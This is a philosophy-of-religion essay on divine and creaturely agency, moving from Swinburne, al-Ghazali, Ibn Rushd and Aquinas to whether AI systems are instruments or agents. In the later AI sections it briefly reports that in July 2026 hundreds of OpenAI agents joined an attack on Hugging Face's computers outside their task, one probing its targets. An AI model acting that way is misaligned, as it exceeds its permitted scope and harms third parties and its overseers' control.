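Terence Penelhum objected that without bodies, nothing would distinguish one spirit from another. We can usually tell whether today's visitor is the same person as yesterday's by checking whether the body is the same. Memories alone are not enough, he argued, because we have to be able to check whether a memory is genuine, and we do that by finding out where the person's body was.

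Swinburne answers that a spirit might have a distinctive voice, and that we could compare what the voice says now with what it said before. His main reply is that being the same person doesn't depend on there being evidence of it, so a spirit could remain the same spirit even if nobody could prove it. Penelhum himself suggested that theists could avoid the problem by saying that there can be only one bodiless being, so the question of which one it is never arises. Swinburne dislikes this because many theists also believe in angels and in the spirits of the dead.

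Another worry is how God's will could move anything. When a woman raises her arm, she does nothing else first, but a great deal happens between her brain and her hand. If her nerves were cut, her arm would stay down however hard she willed it to rise. So an action can be basic for the agent and still depend on a mechanism, and in God's case there would be no mechanism. The comparison with raising an arm therefore shows that we understand doing something without doing something else first, but not that we understand how a will could have effects without a mechanism.

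If someone demands a mechanism for everything, a theist can fairly reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists, too, accept some basic laws without a mechanism behind them. But physicists can say precisely what a basic law predicts, whereas few theists claim to know what God will do.

If God's will takes effect directly, without a mechanism, nothing can go wrong between the will and the result. Davidson's climber, by contrast, lost his grip because his wish unnerved him, so the wish caused the right result in the wrong way. Alston also excludes sudden passions and emotional upsets from God, so nothing can go wrong between recognising what is good and willing it. If such a being is possible, it meets Davidson's requirement more easily than people do.

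### Materials, knowledge and ends

Classical theists think God differs from human agents in more than having great power and no body. They claim that God's agency has at least three features that no human being's agency could have.

God creates from nothing, whereas a carpenter needs wood, and what the carpenter does depends partly on the wood. Creation therefore has an agent but no patient, the scholastic term for the thing acted on. It doesn't quite fit Alston's core concept of action, which involves change, because a change needs something that was different before. Elsewhere in the article he gives a better formula for creation, that something comes into existence through the exercise of agency. Theists generally add that God keeps creatures in existence and acts through them, which raises the question of what is left for the creatures to do.

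God's knowledge is also complete, so God never has to experiment or guess. But Alston points out that if a timeless God settles every detail of the world in one act, knowledge of the world can't guide that act, because there are no facts about the world until God acts. Only knowledge of what would be good can guide it. If God instead leaves some choices to free creatures, he can know what they choose and respond to it, although a timeless God would not have to wait to find out.

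Finally, God receives his ends from no one, whereas Professor Plum gets his from neuroscientists and ordinary people get some of theirs from their parents. But theists disagree about where God's ends come from. On the view that Alston calls intellectualism, God recognises what is good and acts accordingly. Voluntarists object that God would then be subject to standards he did not make, so they say that his will creates the standards. In that case at least one act of God's will is not guided by any value, and the answer to Anscombe's question "Why?" about that act would have to be "For no particular reason". She allowed that answer for an occasional idle act, but it is uncomfortable for the act on which all other reasons depend. Intellectualists avoid this problem, but they can say only that nobody gave God goodness as his end, not that he chose it.

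It may still seem puzzling that a God who needs nothing would do anything. Aquinas's remark that God causes goodness because he is good suggests that God acts to give rather than to gain anything. Similarly, a retired teacher who helps a neighbour's child learn to read may need nothing from the child. The comparison doesn't solve the problem of time, though, because the teacher wants something that hasn't happened yet, and a timeless God can't be waiting for anything.

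Some theists solve that problem by giving up timelessness. Open theists believe that God lives through time and that the future is partly unsettled, so even God doesn't know in advance everything that people will freely do. Apologetics315's *The Coherence of Theism by Richard Swinburne* (2013) notes that Swinburne departs from tradition here by understanding "omniscient" in a restricted sense. According to Peped's *Suggested Reading Richard Swinburne Coherence of Theism Ch 12* (2017), Swinburne's God is everlasting and keeps the same basic character, but can change in other ways.

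Process theists hold that the world affects God as well as the other way round, and most of them deny that God created it from nothing. They think God persuades creatures and does not simply determine what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Hartshorne, a leading process philosopher, defined a mind's body as whatever it knows immediately and controls directly, and concluded that the world is God's body. Swinburne also thinks God knows and controls the world in this way, but he doesn't accept Hartshorne's definition. He adds that God could destroy the universe and continue to exist without one, whereas no human being can destroy their body and continue without one.

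These changes bring God's action much closer to ours. If a woman prays for rain and God answers her, an open theist can say that she asked first and God then decided what to do. A classical theist has to say that God timelessly wills that rain follow the prayer. But the open theist's God doesn't know what people will freely do, so he can't be certain how a plan that depends on their choices will turn out unless he is prepared to overrule them.

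## When a maker acts through what it made, which of them acts?

Theists who believe that God answers prayers for rain usually also believe that rain falls from clouds. So if God answers a prayer by watering a field, the clouds seem to have watered it too. Believers can say something similar about nearly every event, since they hold that God made all creatures and keeps them in existence. To decide whether God, the creature, or both act in such cases, we need to know what causes what and what counts as an agent. Medieval Muslim thinkers argued at length about the second question.

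### The man thrown into the fire

In *Tahafut al-Falasifa* (*The Incoherence of the Philosophers*), the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) accused the Muslim followers of Greek philosophy of dishonesty for calling God the agent of the world. According to him, they thought that the world follows from God necessarily, as light follows from the sun. Al-Ghazali held that an agent must will what it does, choose it freely, and know what it wills. By this definition, a lamp doesn't "do" its light or a man his shadow, and the philosophers' God would cause the world without acting.

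Al-Ghazali imagines them replying that there are two kinds of action, natural and voluntary. People say that fire burns, a sword cuts and bread satisfies hunger. If will were part of the meaning of "action", "natural action" would be a contradiction and "voluntary action" would be redundant, yet neither phrase sounds odd. He answers that the phrases are contradictory and redundant, and that we miss this because we are used to metaphors. People speak of seeing with the heart, so we say "he saw it with his eyes" to make clear that we mean real seeing. He thinks we say "voluntary action" to make clear that we mean real action.

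Al-Ghazali's main proof is the example of a man who kills another by throwing him into a fire. The fire was the nearer cause of death, and the man only brought the victim and the fire together, yet everyone calls the man the killer. He argues that when an event depends on two things and only one of them has a will, we should attribute the event to that one, on grounds of both reason and language. He concludes that fire is an agent only figuratively.

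Ibn Rushd (1126–1198), known in Latin as Averroes, answered him point by point in *Tahafut al Tahafut* (*The Incoherence of the Incoherence*). He defines an agent as whatever makes actual what was only potential in something else. Fire, for example, can turn something warm and dry into fire, but only if that thing has the potential to become fire. On this definition fire is an agent in the full sense. He includes knowledge in the definition of will but not of action, because one thing can change another without any knowledge.

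Ibn Rushd adds that an opponent could argue the reverse: natural things act more constantly than people do, so perhaps "voluntary act" is the metaphor. This would be especially awkward for al-Ghazali's school, the Ash'arites, who according to Ibn Rushd denied that humans have free will or any power to affect the world.

He says that the fire in the murder case is the killer's instrument, and that people attribute an act to whoever starts it, not to the instrument. But if a man burns in a fire that nobody chose to start, "nobody would say that the fire burned him metaphorically".

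Ibn Rushd has the stronger argument. We use "killer" to blame people, so the murder case shows whom we blame, and blame may require a will even if action doesn't. Al-Ghazali could still reply, as Davidson did about the ball that breaks a window, that "the fire burned him" is true but only describes a cause. Al-Ghazali would then be defining an intentional agent, while Ibn Rushd would be defining an agent in the wide sense of the scholastics' *agens*.

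They also disagreed about God. Ibn Rushd accepts that al-Ghazali's conclusion would be correct if the philosophers meant only that nothing would exist without God. He denies that they meant this, and says that God does will, though not as human beings do. But in the History of Philosophy podcast interview *Richard Taylor on Averroes*, Taylor says that God can't be a maker directly in Ibn Rushd's metaphysics. If Taylor is right, al-Ghazali's suspicion was partly justified.

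They also disagreed about the fire itself. Birgül's *Discussion of Causality Based on the Conceptions of Nature of Ibn Rushd* traces their dispute over causes to different conceptions of nature. Al-Ghazali says that when a man moves his hand in a basin of water, the hand's movement is the man's action but the water's movement is God's. This is a problem for his proof. If God moves the water, then presumably God also burns the victim, and the death depends on two wills, God's and the killer's. The rule that we should attribute an event to the one thing that wills then no longer identifies the killer.

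### An arrow with no aim of its own

Thomas Aquinas agreed with Ibn Rushd that natural things are agents. But he also claimed that every agent acts for an end, which seems to give even fire a purpose. He argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that if an agent were not directed towards a particular effect, it would have no more tendency to do one thing than another. Fire heats things and doesn't cool them, so something must direct it towards heating. A natural tendency directs fire, while the will, guided by reason, directs human beings.

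Aquinas's example of a thing that reaches an end without knowing it is an arrow, which flies to the target because an archer aimed it. He thinks that natural things without knowledge must likewise be directed by someone who has it, and he uses this as an argument for God's existence. This is a much larger claim than that things can reach an end without knowing it. The "end" of fire seems to be little more than its regular result, and someone who explains that result by chemistry can accept that fire has an end without believing that anyone directs it.

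Aquinas also points out where the comparison fails. The archer forces a movement on the arrow that it would not have made by itself. Creatures receive their own nature from God, so fire's tendency to heat belongs to the fire even though God gave it. We would say that the archer hit the target and that the arrow was only the means. But Aquinas thinks that when God heats a room by means of a fire, the fire heats it too.

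### Three accounts of burning cotton

Al-Ghazali's example of a natural cause was fire touching cotton. According to *Tahafut al-Falasifa*, the philosophers held that if we knew fire would touch cotton at a certain time, we would know that the cotton would burn. Theists have explained the burning in three main ways.

Occasionalists say that God alone causes the cotton to burn, and that contact with fire only provides the occasion. Later in the same book, al-Ghazali argues that we see the cotton burn when the fire touches it, but never see the fire make it burn. On this view, God regularly produces the burning after the contact, and we come to expect it. Scholars disagree about whether he held this view or only defended it as possible, since he also describes an alternative in which fire has a nature of its own. Silva (2016), in *Divine Action and Thomism*, explains that the Muslim theologians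 in this tradition thought God creates the universe anew at every instant, so the charred cotton would be a new creation rather than something the fire made out of the old cotton.

On this account the fire does nothing. Silva reports Ibn Rushd's objection that without natural causes there could be no scientific knowledge and no way to argue from the world to its cause. The claim about scientific knowledge is doubtful. Scientists can learn a great deal from reliable regularities, which God's habits would supply, and Silva notes that occasionalism seemed to fit the new physics of the seventeenth century very well.

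Conservationists say that God keeps the fire and the cotton in existence, and that the fire then burns the cotton by its own power. Kittle (2022), in *God is (Probably) a Cause among Causes*, calls this "mere conservationism" and distinguishes it from deism, the view that the world has needed no upkeep since God made it. In *Tahafut Al-Tahafut*, Ibn Rushd thinks the world needs its agent for as long as it exists, unlike a finished house, which no longer needs its builder. Part of his reason is that the world's substance is always in motion.

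Conservationism gives the fire a large causal role, but it has trouble explaining how the fire could produce ash without God's direct involvement. If no created thing can exist for a moment without God's direct support, the ash needs that support from its first moment. God then seems directly involved in producing the ash, and not only in sustaining the fire that produced it. A conservationist could answer that the fire alone accounts for the ash's first moment and God supports the ash afterwards, but it is hard to see why the ash should need God only from then on.

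Concurrentists say that God and the creature each truly and immediately cause the creature's effect. Kittle borrows three claims from Louis Mancha to distinguish the positions: God created everything, God must keep everything in existence, and God acts immediately in what creatures do. Deists accept the first claim, and conservationists accept the first two. Concurrentists accept all three but, unlike occasionalists, hold that creatures act as well.

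| Account | What God does when the cotton burns | What the fire does |
|---|---|---|
| Deism | Nothing beyond having made the world | Burns the cotton |
| Conservationism | Keeps the fire and the cotton in existence | Burns the cotton by itself |
| Concurrentism | Keeps them in existence and burns the cotton with the fire | Burns the cotton with God |
| Occasionalism | Burns the cotton | Nothing, though its contact is the occasion |

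### Can two causes each produce the whole effect?

Aquinas was a concurrentist. He called God the primary cause, meaning the giver of being and power to everything, and called creatures secondary causes, which act by the power they receive. Silva sets out the four ways in which, according to Aquinas, God causes what a creature does:

1. God gives the fire its power to burn.
2. God keeps that power in existence, as a remedy that preserves a man's sight makes him see.
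3. God applies the power, as a man applies a knife's sharpness by moving the knife.
4. God uses the fire as an instrument to produce something beyond its own power, namely the existence of the effect.

When a man cuts with a knife, the whole cut comes from each of them in a different way, rather than half from each. Aquinas says the same of God and nature. A natural cause such as fire still makes a difference, because it determines what kind of effect there will be. Aquinas nevertheless holds that the first cause is "more the cause" of the effect than the second (quoted in McGowan 2023, *The Necessity of Primary Causes*), because the second gets its power from the first.

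According to Aquinas, God could burn the cotton without fire but uses fire out of generosity, not from any lack of power. O'Meara (2018) takes the title *The Dignity of Being a Cause* from Aquinas's remark that God gives creatures the dignity of causality. Aquinas also thought that created things would seem pointless if they had no activity of their own.

Peter Olivi, a thirteenth-century Franciscan, thought that no action could come totally and immediately from two agents. In Kittle's modern version of the worry, if the natural causes and the laws of nature are enough to explain the burning, nothing is left for another cause to explain. Similarly, if two people push a car and one is pushing hard enough to account for all its movement, the other must be contributing nothing.

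A Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) can answer that the two people are independent because neither gives the other her strength, whereas the knife cuts only when the hand moves it. Perhaps, then, two complete causes exclude each other only if neither depends on the other. If so, God and the fire do not exclude each other, because the fire depends on God. This answer is reasonable, but the comparison is imperfect because we can see and measure what the hand adds to the knife but cannot measure what God adds to the fire.

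Another answer is that depending on God is unlike depending on an ordinary cause. Silva, in *Causal and non-causal explanations in theology*, starts from Aquinas's idea that a cause is whatever something depends on for what it is or becomes. Philosophers also discuss a kind of dependence called grounding, which many regard as non-causal. A statue depends on a sculptor for having been made, and at every moment it depends on its clay for its weight, but the clay and the sculptor don't compete. If the fire depended on God in a way like this, they wouldn't compete either. Silva considers this reading but finds the reasons for calling the dependence causal somewhat stronger. A theist who preferred the non-causal reading would also have to explain why God *acts* in the fire, since the clay doesn't act in the statue.

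### A decision about a wallet

It is hardest to say who acts when the creature is a person. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and freely decides to return it. Conservationists say that God keeps her in existence but she alone makes the decision. Ash'arite occasionalists said that God creates her act and she "acquires" it, but their critics found it hard to tell acquiring an act from doing nothing. Concurrentists have to say that the decision comes wholly from her and wholly from God.

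If God's causing the decision guarantees it, the person making it looks uncomfortably like Ernie, whose life the goddess Diana planned before he was born. Aquinas replies that God moves each thing according to its nature, so that fire burns necessarily and a will chooses freely. William Carroll, a Thomist whom Silva quotes, similarly says that God "causes chance events to be chance events". On this view, the decision is free because God causes it.

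Whether this works depends on what freedom requires. If a choice is free as long as no other creature or force of nature determines it, God could cause the woman's choice and leave it free. But many philosophers think a choice is free only if nothing outside the chooser determines it, and God is not part of her.

W. Matthews Grant, a philosopher who defends Aquinas's view, tries to meet even this stricter requirement. He argues that God's causing the decision consists only in the decision's depending on God, not in something in God that comes first and makes her decide. Nothing prior to the decision then guarantees it, so God no longer seems to force her. But if everything in God would have been the same had she kept the wallet, it is hard to understand how God chooses which decision she makes. Kittle calls Grant's attempt sophisticated but rejects it.

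If the woman keeps the wallet, God seems to be the cause of a theft. Olivi had this further problem in mind when he mentioned the acts of an evil will. Aquinas compares wrongdoing to a limp, in which the power of walking supplies all the movement and the crooked leg makes it uneven. He holds that God is likewise the source of whatever is real in a bad act, while the defect comes from the person.

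The comparison suits someone who forgets to return the wallet, since something is missing from what she does. It suits a carefully planned theft less well, because the plan itself is wrong, and making a plan takes thought and effort. It also oddly implies that failing is the only thing people can do without God.

### Double agency

Austin Farrer, a twentieth-century Oxford theologian, defended what he called double agency. Silva describes it as the view that God acts in and through what creatures do, without forcing them or competing with them, so that a single event is an act of both. Farrer thought we can't conceive of the "causal joint", the point at which God's action connects with the creature's. The physicist and theologian John Polkinghorne objected that this rests on faith alone and explains nothing. A defender of Farrer could say that any joint we could describe would be another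 mechanism within creation, and we could then ask how God acts on that mechanism.

In *God and Creation in Christian Theology* (1988), Kathryn Tanner gave a reason not to expect a point where God's action ends and a creature's begins. If two cooks make a soup, the more one does, the less is left for the other, because they are the same kind of thing and share one task. Tanner denies that God is one thing among others, so a creature doesn't have to do less for God to do more. On her account, a creature gets all its power from God, so the more God gives it, the more it can do. She presents these claims mainly as rules for talking consistently about God and creatures. Under these rules, believers should not describe God as one more item in the world or limit how far God's creative action reaches. The rules don't describe how God acts, and Tanner doesn't claim they do.

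Theologians sometimes illustrate the point with a novel. In *Crime and Punishment*, Raskolnikov kills a pawnbroker because he has talked himself into it, and also because Dostoevsky wrote the scene. Both explanations are complete, and they don't compete. But Raskolnikov didn't really kill anyone. The two explanations are compatible because one of them applies only within the story, and theists don't believe that people are characters in a story.

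The Catholic theologian Karl Rahner saw the difficulty about freedom as part of a larger one. As O'Meara explains, he found it just as mysterious that a finite being can exist as something distinct from an infinite God. Someone who already accepts that creatures exist alongside God may therefore see no special problem in their acting alongside God. But the cases differ, because God and the creature are each supposed to wholly produce a free decision, while a stone can exist alongside God even if there is nothing that both of them wholly produce.

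### A storm on Saturday

Kittle has two objections to theologians who use the distinction between primary and secondary causes in this way. These theologians include Elizabeth Johnson and Denis Edwards, who say that God is not "a cause among causes".

The first objection concerns how these theologians use analogy. Ordinarily, if one agent causes the whole of something, no other agent does. An agent that causes something also ordinarily has some control over it. According to Kittle, they drop the first rule because "cause" applies to God only by analogy, but keep the second because they want God to guide the world.

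Aquinas's example of health includes a principle for deciding which rules to keep. A medicine can be healthy without being alive, because we call it healthy only for its effect on an animal. That principle doesn't help here, since we don't call creatures causes merely because they are related to something God does. Without another principle, Kittle says, dropping one rule and keeping the other is special pleading. If God's action is beyond our knowledge, we also can't know that God guides anything.

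This is a good objection to anyone who appeals only to mystery, and Kittle limits it to them. The comparison with the knife offers the kind of principle he asks for: causes exclude each other when they are independent, while any cause that acts knowingly has control. He could fairly reply that this principle needs more support than one comparison with a tool.

For his second objection, Kittle assumes the distinction makes sense and asks what it achieves. Johnson and Edwards want God to guide events and respond to them without breaking the laws of nature. Suppose those laws are deterministic and a storm is due on Saturday. God, as primary cause, is at work in every gust and drop of rain. But if God may act only in line with the laws, God can't prevent the storm. God could have avoided it only by choosing different laws or a different beginning for the universe, which a deist's God could have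 done too.

If the laws leave some events open and God doesn't settle them, God has no more control than before. If God does settle them, God guides the world at the points where nature leaves a gap. Polkinghorne and others had proposed something like this, and Johnson rejects it. Free decisions don't give God more control either. If the woman with the wallet settles her own decision, and God respects her nature, then God has to go along with whatever she decides.

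Thomists can reply that the example wrongly puts God inside time, watching a storm approach, whereas a timeless God wills the whole course of events in a single act. Silva quotes the biologist and priest Nicanor Austriaco, who says that from all eternity God ordained a chance mutation connected with human language to happen at a particular time and place. Such a God never needs to change the course of events to control it. But in a deterministic world this control comes from choosing the laws and the beginning, so Kittle is right that acting in each raindrop adds nothing to it.

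Silva replied to earlier critics that they consider only the first two of Aquinas's four ways. He says God also applies each creature's power, knowingly and willingly, and so guides what it does. McGowan quotes Aquinas's example of a cook, who causes the cooking by applying fire. But a cook guides the cooking by deciding when and where to use the fire. A cook who could use it only when and where it was going to burn anyway would guide nothing, and Kittle thinks God is in the same position if he may not break the laws.

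The most effective reply is to reject the ban. Aquinas thought that God usually acts through secondary causes but can act without them, as in a miracle. Edwards suggests that even miracles come about through secondary causes, perhaps ones that scientists haven't discovered, and McGowan argues that this departs from Aquinas. She also wonders how God could "respect" the laws of nature if, as Edwards believes, they are only our descriptions of what happens. Kittle's argument avoids this problem because it works just as well if God must respect the natural powers of things. But someone who allows miracles can say that God could simply stop the storm, so Kittle's second objection is much stronger against Johnson and Edwards than against Aquinas.

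Even if we allow miracles, it is still unclear who acts when the woman returns the wallet. We can see how a whole cut comes from both a hand and a knife because the knife decides nothing. But the woman decides to return the wallet, and the more her decision resembles the knife's cutting, the harder it is to believe that the decision is hers.

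## Do theologians regard a machine as an instrument or as a partial agent?

Many theologians regard a computer as an instrument like a knife, which nobody thinks makes decisions. Others think that people who build machines in their own likeness pass on a share of their agency. These views are less opposed than they look, because the scholastic idea of an instrument also covers servants and horses, which plainly act.

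### The saw and the bench

An instrumental cause produces its effect because something else moves it. Aquinas's example is a saw. It cuts wood because of its own form, which includes a hard, jagged edge, but it makes a bench only when a carpenter moves it.

Frost, in *What is Instrumental Causation?*, divides Aquinas's view into three claims. Applied to the bench, they are:

1. The saw has two actions. It cuts by its own power, and it makes a bench, which goes beyond that power.
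2. It does the second only while the carpenter, the "principal cause", moves it.
3. By moving the saw, the carpenter lends it his power to make benches. His idea of the bench is in a way in the moving saw, and it leaves the saw when he stops.

Even as an instrument, a saw makes a real contribution, since the carpenter chooses it over a hammer because he needs something that cuts. A user also doesn't have to push a thing for it to count as an instrument. According to Frost, Aquinas thinks that a king moves his servant by giving an order, and a rider moves a horse by showing it a carrot. Aristotle called a slave a living tool. So calling something an instrument describes its relation to its user and leaves open what it can do by itself.

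### Machine learning as a tool

Davison (2024), in *Tools are for the worker*, applies this idea to machine learning. He takes his title from Aquinas and argues that such systems should serve human ends, with their makers and users in the primary position. He doesn't look down on tools, since they let people do things they otherwise couldn't. But he holds that an instrument, by definition, acts only because an agent moves it.

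The benefit scorer fits this description well. Its own action is to multiply and add. Stopping a claimant's payment goes beyond this, and the scorer does it only because the welfare office has connected it to the payment system. If the office disconnects it, the scorer can still add, just as the saw stays sharp after the carpenter puts it down.

A language-model agent is harder to treat as an instrument. A user asks once for a train ticket, and the system may then work for an hour without further instructions. Davison could compare it to Aquinas's arrow, which flies on after the archer lets go. But the king's servant is a better model for a system that revises its plans, because he can find another route when something blocks his path, and an arrow can't. The servant, however, carries out the order because he understands it and is willing to obey. Anyone who uses him as the model has to credit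 the machine with something like understanding and willingness, or explain how it can carry out orders without them.

An instrument can also do something its user didn't want. If a saw slips and cuts the carpenter's thumb, it cuts by its own sharpness, and the wound is no part of making a bench. The attack on Hugging Face was a little like this. OpenAI had started its agents but hadn't directed them at that company's computers. To explain the attack, we have to look at what the agents themselves could do and were inclined to do, and calling them instruments doesn't tell us that.

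Davison can answer that people gave the agents these powers too, as a toolmaker gives the saw its edge. This is a good reason to hold people responsible, but not to deny that the machine acts, because Aquinas thinks that creatures act even though God gives them their powers and uses them as instruments. Frost explains that Catholic theologians value the idea of an instrument because it combines real activity with dependence.

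### Three Catholic texts

Three recent Catholic texts compare machines with people, and they differ in authority. In January 2025, the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas* explains that Pope Francis commissioned the note, and that the note's 117 paragraphs distinguish what machines do from intelligence in the fullest sense, which includes conscience, responsibility and openness to truth. The departments hold that a human being is truly a moral agent and a machine is not.

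The Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture brought together the North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists who wrote *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025). The work draws on *Antiqua et Nova* but is not itself official teaching.

An encyclical, a formal letter from the pope, ranks above both. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV (2026) discusses AI under the heading "A valuable tool that requires vigilance". He signed the letter on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial workers (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo XIV begins by saying that humanity has to choose whether to build a new Tower of Babel, which leaves the choice to people rather than their tools.

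The research group's book contains a detailed case for this view, including several independent arguments in its fourth chapter that an AI cannot have true agency.

### Choosing means but not ends

The chapter starts with Amazon's description of an AI agent as software that chooses its own tasks to reach a predetermined goal. A travel agent does something similar when she finds flights for the dates a client has given her. According to the chapter, a machine can choose means in this way, but people also deliberate about ends. People make art, adopt children, go on hunger strike and die for their friends, and none of this helps them to survive or reproduce. An AI system can't choose a different task or refuse one that people have programmed it to perform.

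This now looks doubtful as a claim about behaviour. In July 2026 one of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and hundreds of others joined it although it wasn't part of their task. The writers could reply that all these agents were following their programming, since they say this of anything a system does, even when nobody can trace the behaviour to its source. But then no behaviour could count against the claim, and it would mean only that training shapes what machines do, as upbringing shapes what people do.

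The claim about ends doesn't depend on how well machines reason, so better models wouldn't undermine it. But it establishes only a difference of degree between people and machines, though a large one. The writers follow Aquinas in saying that human beings are directed towards an ultimate good and deliberate about the particular goods that serve as means to it. On this account, people, like machines, choose means to an end they didn't choose, but the human end is much broader. A woman who wants a good life still has to work out whether that means medicine, a family or a convent, whereas the benefit scorer has nothing of the kind to work out. A language-model agent instructed to "be helpful" is somewhere in between.

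### Does it know what it is doing?

The writers' deeper objection is that an AI has no conscious inner life. They rely on Searle's Chinese room argument to deny that its words have original intentionality.

They then argue that making language models larger is unlikely to make them conscious, relying on claims that such models reason badly. They quote Gary Marcus's claim in *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) that these techniques have no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences. Marcus first published those words in 2012, long before ChatGPT. They also cite Erik Larson's claim, in a 2021 book, that computers lack abduction, C. S. Peirce's term for forming a hypothesis to explain an observation. A doctor does this when she suspects that a single infection is causing a patient's rash, fever and stiff neck.

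Newer systems have made these claims out of date. *Non-Human Agents*, by Rufiner, Funes and colleagues, describes two models that were already available when the chapter appeared, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem in steps. It compares the move from earlier chatbots to o1 with the move from quick intuition to deliberate reasoning. The agents of July 2026 went much further. One of them had others check whether Hugging Face's computers also ran the practice targets, which was at least a good imitation of forming and testing a hypothesis. Calling it only an imitation is no longer an objection about what such systems can do.

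The argument from interiority doesn't need the outdated claims, since Searle's argument covers any program, however well it reasons. Rufiner and colleagues likewise say that the new models show no genuine understanding or subjective consciousness. But without the outdated claims, the chapter has one less reason for thinking that conscious machines are a long way off. Poor reasoning can be evidence that a machine has no inner life only if good reasoning is some evidence that it has one.

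The chapter also blames the widespread belief in machine agency on six theories, from behaviourism to utilitarianism, which it says make people sound like machines. This may be historically correct, but a belief can have a bad origin and still be true. Materialism is the most important of the six here, because the chapter claims that a machine's activities are completely material while human agency goes beyond the material. If so, no improvement in machines of this kind will give them human agency, but the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that people have an immaterial part.

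### Optimising a friendship

Finally, the chapter argues that agency is not optimisation. An optimiser tries to maximise some quantity, but human goods such as food, company and truth can't all be measured on one scale. Relationships in particular go wrong when someone tries to make them efficient. A man who works out the least time he can spend with a friend without losing her has misunderstood friendship. According to Scherz and Green's contributors, even someone who tried to be as loving as possible in order to get into heaven would be turning love into a means.

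They also deny that good is a product, like something made in a factory. They say many small poverty programmes have done well in randomised trials and then failed on a larger scale, because their success had depended on their founders' dedication. In their view, the core of human agency is to will the good of everyone.

This argument also holds up, because it doesn't depend on what language models can do. But it shows at most that *human* agency is more than optimisation, so a machine that optimises could still be a lesser kind of agent. Some theists think that even the highest kind of agency is compatible with optimising. Leibniz, for example, believed that God created the best of all possible worlds, and he still considered God an agent.

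The argument also relies on a hasty inference from how developers train a system to what the system does. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network so that it earns a higher score, but the finished network need not have a higher score as its goal. Similarly, natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but some of those descendants adopt children, an example from the chapter itself.

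### Copies of copies

In *A Theological Account of Artificial Moral Agency*, Xu (2023), a theologian in the Reformed tradition of John Calvin and others, grants machines a little more agency. Xu thinks that Floridi and Sanders wrongly treat morality as something one can model like data, and that Johnson connects machines with people only through the machines' usefulness. Xu bases the connection on what people and machines *are*, using the old terms archetype (an original pattern) and ectype (a copy of it). Franciscus Junius (d. 1602) used these terms to distinguish God's knowledge of himself from the knowledge of God that creatures can have. Herman Bavinck later applied them to human beings, who in his view are the image of God and don't merely bear it.

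Xu's argument has five steps:

1. God is the archetype and human beings are the ectype.
2. As copies of God, people create things too, though God creates out of nothing and people create out of something.
3. God passed morality on to human beings in creating them. When people make computers, they likewise pass on morality, because they build in their own values.
4. Human creation is essentially different from God's, so the moral agency of a machine is different from a person's. It is partial, and concerns only particular moral issues.
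5. The machine's agency is an extension of human agency, so people remain responsible for what they do with it.

Xu borrows the phrase "partial moral agency" from Mahi Hardalupas, who gives four conditions for a full moral agent: we can evaluate its actions by moral rules, it acts according to such rules, it could follow different ones, and it has a moral motive, such as believing the action is right. Xu reports that present machines can meet only some of these conditions, chiefly the first three. In Xu's main example, a church uses a "carebot" to send its members Bible verses that suit their troubles, so that the minister has more time for the dying. The carebot extends the minister's care, but the minister remains responsible for it.

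The third step applies too widely. A potter is also a copy of God who creates something, so by this reasoning her pots should have partial moral agency. Xu can answer that researchers model intelligent machines on themselves, while potters don't model pots on themselves. But then a machine's agency depends on how closely it resembles a person, and the theology of creation no longer settles the question.

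The fourth step assumes that different ways of making things produce different kinds of things. But a miracle can produce the same kind of thing as a vineyard. In John's Gospel, Jesus turns water into wine at a wedding, and the steward, who doesn't know where it came from, praises it as good wine.

If the last step held for every copy, so that the original was always responsible for what its copy does, God would be responsible for human sins, which would be awkward for a Christian. Xu avoids this result by insisting that people have full moral agency although they are copies of God. But then being a copy is not enough to make a machine's agency partial or to leave responsibility with its maker, and some other feature of machines must explain both.

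Xu suggests that machines lack the personal side of morality. One reason given is that computers are standardised and can't cope with varying circumstances. This was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, after hundreds of runs of one model produced answers on different sides over an attack. The other reason comes from Robert Sparrow, who points out that a moral decision, unlike a scientific result, belongs to the person who makes it. If a daughter has to decide whether to move her father into a nursing home, she can't look up the answer. This is a convincing reason for her not to leave the decision to a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine could never face a decision of its own.

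Rufiner and colleagues ask whether machines might indirectly reflect God, since people are made in God's image and build machines that resemble people. The answer depends on what the image of God is. If it is a capacity such as reason or creativity, they think AI only simulates it and also lacks a soul. If it is a relationship, AI lacks the love and mutual recognition that a real relationship requires. If it is the task of looking after the world, AI can help, for instance by monitoring a forest for fires.

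They put most weight on relationship, following the theologian Jürgen Moltmann, for whom the image of God is first of all God's relationship with people. But if God begins that relationship, it is hard to see how anyone could know that God will never begin one with a machine. They could answer that the machine would have to be able to respond, which again makes consciousness the deciding question.

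Rufiner and colleagues deny that AI is a moral agent, because it lacks consciousness, free will and moral understanding, and they quote Pope Francis telling the leaders of the G7 countries that "it is always up to human beings to make the decision". Yet they don't think "tool" is obviously the final answer. Some philosophical accounts treat AI as an instrument, while others start from its relations with people and blur the boundary between agents, and they expect that new accounts may be needed. They also observe that people can understand others, whether animals, machines or God, only by comparison with themselves, which in their view makes knowledge possible but sometimes leads to mistakes.

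### A man who did not answer

Jewish tradition has a much older story about an artificial person. In the Babylonian Talmud (tractate Sanhedrin), the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. Rabbi Zeira speaks to the man and, when he doesn't answer, tells him to return to his dust. Later readers called such a being a golem. Just before the story, Rava says that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and that only their sins separate them from God. So for Rava the gap between divine and human creation seems to be partly moral, whereas Xu thinks it is essential.

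Rabbi Zeira tested his visitor by asking a question to see whether it would answer, and Descartes proposed a similar test in 1637. According to Rufiner and colleagues, Descartes thought that machines might copy much of human behaviour but would be unable to converse or reason. Language-model agents can answer questions, so rejecting them would require a different test.

Around 1700 Rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided that it could not, since Rabbi Zeira would hardly have destroyed a golem that could be counted. The question concerns membership in a community, which a golem's abilities do not necessarily settle. Fenoglio makes much the same point about machines and promises.

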